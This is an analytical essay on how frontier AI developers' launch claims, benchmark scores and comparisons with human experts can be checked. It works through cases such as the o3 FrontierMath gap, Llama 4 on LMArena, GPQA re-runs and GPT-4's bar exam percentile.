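# Hype and calibration in frontier AI launch announcements

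## What a model launch claims and how a claim can be checked

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They release new models every few months and publish claims about what each one can do and how dangerous it is. A launch announcement is everything a developer publishes or says for a release: the blog post, the tables of scores, the technical report, the demonstrations, the press briefing and the remarks of executives. Most of the evidence in an announcement comes from the developer, which is also selling the model.

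### What a developer publishes, and for whom

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 had the usual parts. The blog post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), opens with achievements from testing before release. A table compares the model's results on 14 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models, with those of older Claude models and of rivals from OpenAI and Google. The launch also included customer testimonials and a system card, the developer's technical report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) noted that Anthropic had selected the testimonials. He also found that either Fable 5.2 or its sister model, Mythos 5.2, led on 13 of the table's 15 score lines, several of which had no figure for Google's newest model.

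Some of a launch happens out of public view. In September, OpenAI held a closed press briefing for GPT-6 Astra and gave reporters its materials in advance (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Executives may make stronger claims in such a briefing than the company does in writing.

Different audiences look for different things in a launch. Franzen, who writes for companies that buy AI, thought the most useful number in the Fable launch was probably $6.72, the average cost of a task on one coding benchmark. Two days after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), asking whether the safety verdicts followed from the tests. Economists treat launches as news for investors. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses 47 model releases to study market expectations about AI.

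### Five kinds of claim

Launch claims fall into five kinds: measured scores, comparisons with people, feats, predictions and statements about risk. Each kind can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to know which kind a claim is.

Measured scores fill most of the tables. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% for the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many academic fields, with the use of tools. Someone other than the developer could show that figure to be false by repeating the test with the same model and settings and getting a clearly different result. The settings matter because a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that developers often publish coding scores with very little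 of this information. Anthropic's table does include notes. According to them, Fable ran at a higher effort setting (roughly, how much computing a model may spend on a task) than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one coding benchmark, and each company's model faced different tasks on one cybersecurity benchmark. Even if every score in such a row is correct, the row doesn't settle which model is better.

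Checking a claim that a model outperforms people also requires evidence about the people. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 surpassed industry professionals on GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. That claim would be false if graders who didn't know whose work they were judging preferred the work of comparable professionals who had the same instructions and a fair amount of time. Even if the claim is true, whether the model could do a professional's job depends on how much of that job the tasks cover.

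Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 and its sister model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is a claim about a feat, a single thing a model did. To formalize a proof is to rewrite it in a language that lets a computer check every step, so the formalization is about as checkable as a claim can be. It fails if the checking program rejects the proof, or if the statement proved is not Fermat's. An outsider would need the logs to check the 30 hours or the amount of human help. A single success also doesn't show how many attempts failed.

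Other claims are predictions. Anthropic described the research abilities of the previous model, Fable 5.1, as "an early glimpse of how AI will soon contribute to scientific progress". This would be hard to show false because it gives no date or amount. A prediction needs an event and a deadline to be testable, and a probability if readers are to measure how confident the company is.

Statements about risk include both warnings and reassurances, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Testers could contradict these judgements by finding that novices do no better with the model than without it, or that better prompting brings out expert skill that the developer missed.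 Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", which is harder to check. A year without such harm is likely whether the risk is low or moderate, and a disaster would be strong evidence against "low" but would not strictly refute it.

The best a reader can do with such a verdict is ask beforehand what result would change it. Developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for vetted users. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that it had not crossed the next biological threshold, but still wanted to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

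### The outside checkers

Five organisations do much of the outside testing that bears on these claims. Epoch AI is a research group whose main measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It also has an initiative to audit benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Artificial Analysis is an independent company that runs every widely available model through a common set of tests, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles and environments, and scores new models on them. METR is a research organisation that measures how much models can do on their own, including how far they can speed up AI research. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests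 advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

These bodies are independent of the developers but have some involvement in the launches. OpenAI's post introducing its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes praise from staff of the ARC Prize Foundation and Epoch AI. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 includes separate sections on tests by METR and the UK institute. The developer decides who may test a model before release and which sentences to quote, though these ties do not make the findings wrong.

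Some claims are exact but cannot be checked from outside the company. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Testing that figure requires Anthropic's usage records.

### Hype, calibration and three ways to go wrong

Hype is a claim that states, or is meant to suggest, more than the evidence supports. A set of claims is calibrated when their strength or probability matches how often, or how far, they prove true. Calibration therefore has to be judged across a developer's record, while a single sentence can be hype. A developer can be poorly calibrated by claiming too little as well as too much.

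An individual claim can be false, true but misleading, or too vague to test. Outright falsehood seems to be the least common fault, at least for scores. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed several launches in July 2024 and concluded in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct" while headline claims often mislead. This was one expert's judgement, not a count, and the tests have since become far more complicated, but it suggests that readers should check headline claims first.

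Chan's example of a true but misleading claim comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps and usually raises scores, but the other models' results came from tests without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the method used for the other models, which reduced its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompting for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

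In a more recent safety claim, made in a companion post for business buyers, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal test of computer use. The rates in OpenAI's launch table are 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. Those runs left out the automatic review that OpenAI normally provides to users of two of its main work products. With the review on, the rates in the same table are 1.8% and 4.3%, a reduction of 58%. A company that plans to keep the review on should expect an improvement closer to 58%.

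Single words can work in the same way. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coined "glosslighting" for the use of a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that the audience takes away the broad meaning and the speaker can claim to have meant only the narrow one. One example is "aligned", which suggests to most people that a system shares human values, although in practice developers measure it by narrow proxies. The term applies even without an intention to deceive, as long as the misleading impression was foreseeable. This is a sensible standard for hype too, because outsiders can compare an impression with the evidence but can seldom establish a motive. Chan also warned that exaggeration need not be deliberate, because even a model's maker has difficulty knowing how well it performs.

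OpenAI's opening line about GPT-6 Astra, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", is vague. Astra led the launch table on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI printed in the same post, Astra scored 61.2 and three Claude models scored higher, the best at 65.7. Neither result refutes the claim, because OpenAI did not tie it to any test. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) finds benchmark claims at launches "nearly indistinguishable" from ordinary advertising. That description fits the slogans but is too strong for the scores, since someone can re-run the tests.

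A claim can also be hard to test because it is about the distant future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation in an undefined future, which are nearly impossible to verify now. A forecast for 2035 can still be tested if it names a clear event, though the test takes years.

### Two measures

For scores, the natural measure is the mean signed gap. Take each score that someone has re-measured, subtract the re-measured value from the reported one, and average the differences:

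mean signed gap = sum of (reported − re-measured) ÷ number of scores

A positive result means that the developer's figures were too high on average. Keeping the plus and minus signs lets accidental errors in both directions cancel out, leaving any consistent tendency to score high or low. On tests where a lower score is better, such as rates of misbehaviour, the subtraction must be reversed. The scores must also share a unit. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 mixes percentages with Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons, and an average across the two would be meaningless.

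The result also depends on what the re-run holds fixed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the foundation's own. OpenAI's number was true, since the gap is zero with OpenAI's settings, but the gap is +37.2 points with the foundation's settings, which matters to anyone comparing Astra with a model that did not have OpenAI's harness. Gaps can also be negative. OpenAI gave Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, and two months later Anthropic listed the same model at 68.1%. If Anthropic's figure came from a fresh run, OpenAI had understated its model's score by 3.5 points. Matching scores in two companies' tables are not necessarily confirmation, because one company may have copied the other's score.

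*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) roughly estimates how much the benchmarks reported across the industry favour the models. It compares models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers have publicly reported with their ability on other benchmarks. Models looked better by 0.12 units on the reported benchmarks, which equals between two and three months of progress on a scale where the frontier advanced about 0.55 units a year. The comparison captures the choice of tests and any tuning towards them, but does not check whether the reported scores were accurate.

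The Brier score is the appropriate measure for predictions. It equals (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

High confidence improves a forecaster's average Brier score only when it is justified. A forecaster who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. One who says 90% and is right half the time averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Verbal claims must be converted to probabilities before they can be scored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims with phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". If an "unlikely" event happened, the score would be 0.81 if the word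 meant 10% and 0.49 if it meant 30%.

A single launch can reveal an error, but not whether the developer is poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated developer makes ten independent predictions at 90% confidence, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one fails, so one failure is not a sign of poor calibration. Three or more failures would happen by chance only about 7% of the time and would begin to suggest overconfidence. The dozens of scores in a launch table are not a large independent sample, because one company ran the tests on one model with the same habits, and a single decision can push many scores in the same direction. OpenAI, for instance, reported Astra's best result at any effort setting. To tell habitual overconfidence from a chance error, a checker needs re-runs from several launches and predictions whose deadlines have passed.

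## How launch posts produce benchmark scores, and what re-running them finds

A developer preparing a table of benchmark scores for a launch chooses the tests, the harness, the number of attempts, which version of its model to enter and which rivals to list beside it. Each choice can raise a score or widen a lead without making any number in the table false. These comparisons now appear mainly in company posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a move away from peer-reviewed papers towards press releases and blog posts, where developers highlight results on selected benchmarks.

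### Which tests and which rivals

If two models are equally good and only noise separates their scores, each will win about 10 of 20 benchmarks. A developer that publishes only its 10 wins can then make its model look better on every benchmark shown. Chan suspected similar selective reporting in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o. The post included six of the ten standard benchmarks from Anthropic's Claude 3 launch, and its selection also differed from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. GPT-4o may have done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but readers couldn't tell from the post.

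Claude 3 Opus also benefited from a flattering comparison. Anthropic's figures put it ahead of GPT-4 by 0.4 points on MMLU, 7.2 on a mathematics test, 14.7 on graduate-level questions and 17.9 on a coding test. The GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's March 2023 launch post for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released the better GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic did mention in a footnote that researchers at Microsoft had reported higher numbers for GPT-4. Chan read the Microsoft code and found that the researchers had used GPT-4 Turbo, without special prompting. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both models.

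Chan still thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model at the time, based on using the models. If Chan was right, Anthropic ranked the models correctly but exaggerated Claude 3's lead.

The rivals' settings matter as much as their age. In the GPT-4o launch, only OpenAI's new model had step-by-step prompting on MMLU. Comparisons can also mislead when every model has the same settings. When Google announced PaLM, it claimed the model outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks. Step-by-step prompting helps most models but often made PaLM worse, so comparing direct answers left out a method that would have helped its rivals. According to Chan, most people now think PaLM was worse for most uses than one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

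### Harness, attempts and hardware

The harness matters most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks of this kind. For each, the model reads a real bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, which must pass tests it has not seen. The harness determines how the model can search, edit and run the code. Epoch AI reported in a newsletter on the difficulties of benchmarking that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on this test by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by even more.

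OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified than Alejandro Cuadron, an outsider, got from running the test. In a blog post, Reiter (2025) called this gaming, but said it "could perhaps be justified". Both judgments make sense, because a common harness is better for comparing models, while a harness built for one model gives a better idea of what that model can do at its best. A launch table is misleading when one model was tested with a harness built for it and the other models were not.

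Extra attempts raise a score quickly. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries. Real gains are smaller, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. Tools also raise scores. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's small o3-mini model solved 20% of the FrontierMath problems when it had eight tries, and 32% when it could use a Python tool.

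The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of programming tasks. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness at six levels of memory and processing power, from a strict cap at the recommended amounts to no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with the strict cap. Up to three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mostly stopped the test environment from crashing, and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the model could succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic concluded that readers should distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science differ by 3.5 points, just above that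 threshold.

Developers sometimes leave tasks out as well. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set.

Outsiders can seldom check such details. LayerLens, a company with its own testing service, counted 101,955 published results and found that 96.5% omitted at least one setting needed for a re-run. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* also reports that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party.

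### The best of many variants

A developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions of a model. If it publishes the score of the version that scored highest, that score will be too high on average, because it is partly due to luck. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

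Meta's launch post for Llama 4 in April 2025 gave its Maverick model a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human votes. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this put Maverick above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but testers soon noticed that the rated version was not the one Meta had released. Meta's post, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, did credit the rating to "an experimental chat version". In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters.

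The Decoder (2025) reported that the released Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The rank exaggerates the drop because many models have nearly the same rating. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of about two million of the site's contests, found that some developers could test many unnamed variants in private and publish a rating only for the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the site in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

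It is possible to calculate how much luck 27 tries can buy. Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that random error, with a bell-shaped distribution, causes all the differences between their ratings. The chance that even the best of them stays less than x standard deviations above the mean is

P(best < x) = Φ(x)^27

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single variant does. For x = 2, Φ(x) is 0.9772, and raising that to the 27th power gives 0.54. There is thus a 46% chance that the best variant lands more than two standard deviations above the mean. Averaged over many repetitions, the best of 27 is almost exactly two standard deviations too high.

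Another experiment by Singh and colleagues helps convert this into rating points. They entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each plus or minus about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation of a rating is about 11 points.

| Equally good variants | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | In rating points, if one standard deviation is 11 |
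|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect lower, at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because more votes shrink the random error. If the standard deviation falls to about 5, the calculation gives 11 points for 50 variants.

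LMArena was right to object to a simulation in the paper that produced much larger gains. The result depended on an assumed spread between variants, and the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena also pointed out that the advantage from a lucky score shrinks as new votes come in. This helps people who check the site weeks later, but a launch post reports the rating from the first day. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Willison thought LMArena's first public response had missed the main point, that a company could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

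Different versions of a model are not equally good, and picking a better one is not in itself a distortion. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap may exist because voters really preferred one version. But a model that pleases voters may not be better at anything else. In another experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

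### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. In December 2024 OpenAI used it to present o3, then its newest model. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in a livestream that all existing models scored under 2%, while o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use a lot of computing on each answer (quoted in BusinessGhana).

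OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which few people knew at the time. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would not get the solutions. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding.

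Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Meyer (2025) reported this in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, along with a claim by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, that OpenAI had staged the presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was.

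OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), about 15 points below the score OpenAI had announced. The random choice of problems would explain a few points of that gap at most.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI lists three possible explanations without choosing between them: OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per answer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, OpenAI offered another explanation, that it had tuned the released model for speed. The BusinessGhana report adds that OpenAI's published December results also included a lower figure than the headline one.

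Under these explanations, the 25% was accurate for a version and a setting that customers never got. Chen mentioned the setting, but the audience of a launch presentation expects the product to perform as shown, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the difference for four months. The re-run gives little support to the suspicion that OpenAI trained on the answers. OpenAI had seen most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorised solutions should have done well there too.

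FrontierMath scores from that period now mean less for another reason. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a final count of errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems, removed 12, and released the new version on 12 June. A wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a failure, so the old version probably understated strong models' scores, whoever ran it.

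On the corrected version of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest in June 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest. Epoch produced these figures itself, using one harness at maximum effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but Anthropic's model scored higher without it, so the access cannot have given OpenAI a decisive advantage.

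### Eight models on GPQA

The o3 case drew attention because the gap was so wide, so it is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Judging ordinary practice requires checking scores that nobody had reason to suspect. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's score with its own.

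| Model | Reported (%) | Epoch's run (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
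| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each gap by its standard error. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points, for example, is 0.55 standard errors. No model's gap came close to 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

The test was too weak to support that. It could flag a gap only if the gap exceeded roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the model. If a developer added 2 points to its true score, a test with a standard error of 2.7 points would flag the difference only about one time in nine.

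Pooling the models makes the test stronger. Mistral has to come out first, because it published no GPQA score, and Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the remaining seven gaps are positive, and the average is +1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.0

The average inflation then plausibly lies between about −1 and +3 points. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least six of seven would be positive about 6% of the time, so the run of positive gaps is suggestive but could be chance. Even the pooled test would miss a uniform 2-point inflation half the time. The data do rule out a typical inflation of 5 points or more for these models on GPQA.

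The independence assumption is doubtful, and the test could understate or overstate the evidence for inflation. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as a random draw of 198 questions would produce. But the developers used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard draw affects both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. That would make the 1.1-point gap stronger evidence than it looks. However, the test ignores random error in the developers' own runs. And if Epoch's set-up produced slightly lower scores for every model, all the gaps would be positive without any inflation, a possibility Epoch acknowledges.

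Choosing one model per developer also left out a known exception. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points, and attributed the difference to settings.

### A wider comparison from 2026

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger comparison, found a larger gap. It compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. SPAR is a fellowship programme for AI safety research, and one fellow, Donahue, did the study, according to *About This Project*.

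The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. An AI model did much of the matching, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. Donahue's own audit lists 27 methodological problems. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a 0.2-point gap between one pair as typical of the overall average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. The interval may also be too narrow, since many of the 194 pairs presumably share a developer and therefore its habits.

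The outside test can also cause a positive gap, because most things that go wrong in such a test lower the score. In Epoch's newsletter experiments, some of the services that host open models cut answers short or refused requests, and the tester counted those as failures. When Epoch ran FrontierMath on an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had to mark 21 of 290 problems as wrong because the connection kept failing. Outside testers also often know less than the developer about how to get the best out of a model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

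This may also explain why the gap is small on GPQA and larger across many benchmarks. GPQA only asks a model to choose among four answers to a question. When Epoch varied the prompt for one model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no wider a range than when it repeated the same set-up. Coding and other agent tests leave far more of the set-up to the tester. For a buyer, the 5-point gap is best read as a rough estimate of how much lower a model scores without the developer's set-up, and only partly as a measure of exaggeration.

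### Contamination

Re-running a benchmark cannot detect contamination. If the model's training data included the answers, this inflates the launch score and the outside tester's score equally, so the two still agree.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns to try to draw out details they should not have known. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

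OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter name that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that the name came from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, which is a rough upper limit on how much such information could have raised the score through these tasks, since the model may have solved some by guessing correctly.

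In the same study, experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, usually tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the tasks in training would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Companies were still reporting small gains near that ceiling as progress in launch posts, but those gains could easily reflect memorization. OpenAI stopped publishing the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder cases of memorization.

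Top scores on the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about a third of its tasks were flawed, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). LayerLens reports that OpenAI audited the test in July 2026 and stopped recommending it.

One remedy is to use problems that have no known answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical questions associated with Paul Erdős, each of which a model must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in the formal language Lean, so a computer can check the proofs. All 68 were still open in August 2026, so no model trained before then can have memorised a solution. Once someone publishes a proof, though, later models may learn it in training, and that problem is no longer a clean test.

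## Claims of expert-level and general intelligence

Developers turn a benchmark score into a comparison with people by choosing a group, finding out how that group does on the same test, and assuming that the test represents some wider ability. GPT-4's bar exam result, probably the best-known claim of this kind, depended heavily on which group was chosen.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the model passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, with 158 of 200 points for multiple choice and 140 of 200 for essays.

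Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report cited none, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam had mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration" in a footnote. The figure roughly matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so Martínez calculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

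| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The estimates in the bottom two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. On Martínez's curve for first-time candidates, about 62% score below 298 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is then

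(0.62 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which in its own conversion table belongs to a score of 300.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. OpenAI's statement was roughly true of February candidates. But most readers of "top 10% of test takers" would picture an ordinary group of candidates, or working lawyers, and compared with those groups GPT-4 was between average and moderately good. OpenAI also described its percentiles as conservative, although the February chart gives the highest figure of the four.

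GPT-4's score was more reliable for multiple choice than for essays. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the answers right on average, compared with 75.7% in the original test. But its score depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. That difference moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates. The essay score is doubtful because the graders did not report using a marking guide, which official graders use. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown.

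Even if GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam were accurate, it would not by itself show that the model could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general principles, not the law of any one state, and multiple-choice questions have little in common with a lawyer's work. People also take the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text.

### "PhD-level" GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI presented GPT-5 as having PhD-level expertise. "PhD-level" comes with no test, field or comparison group, so nobody can recalculate it as Martínez did the bar exam percentile, which referred to a particular exam. The closest measured support came from tests like GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 answered about 85% of graduate-level science questions correctly in both OpenAI's run and Epoch AI's. But a doctorate certifies original research, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

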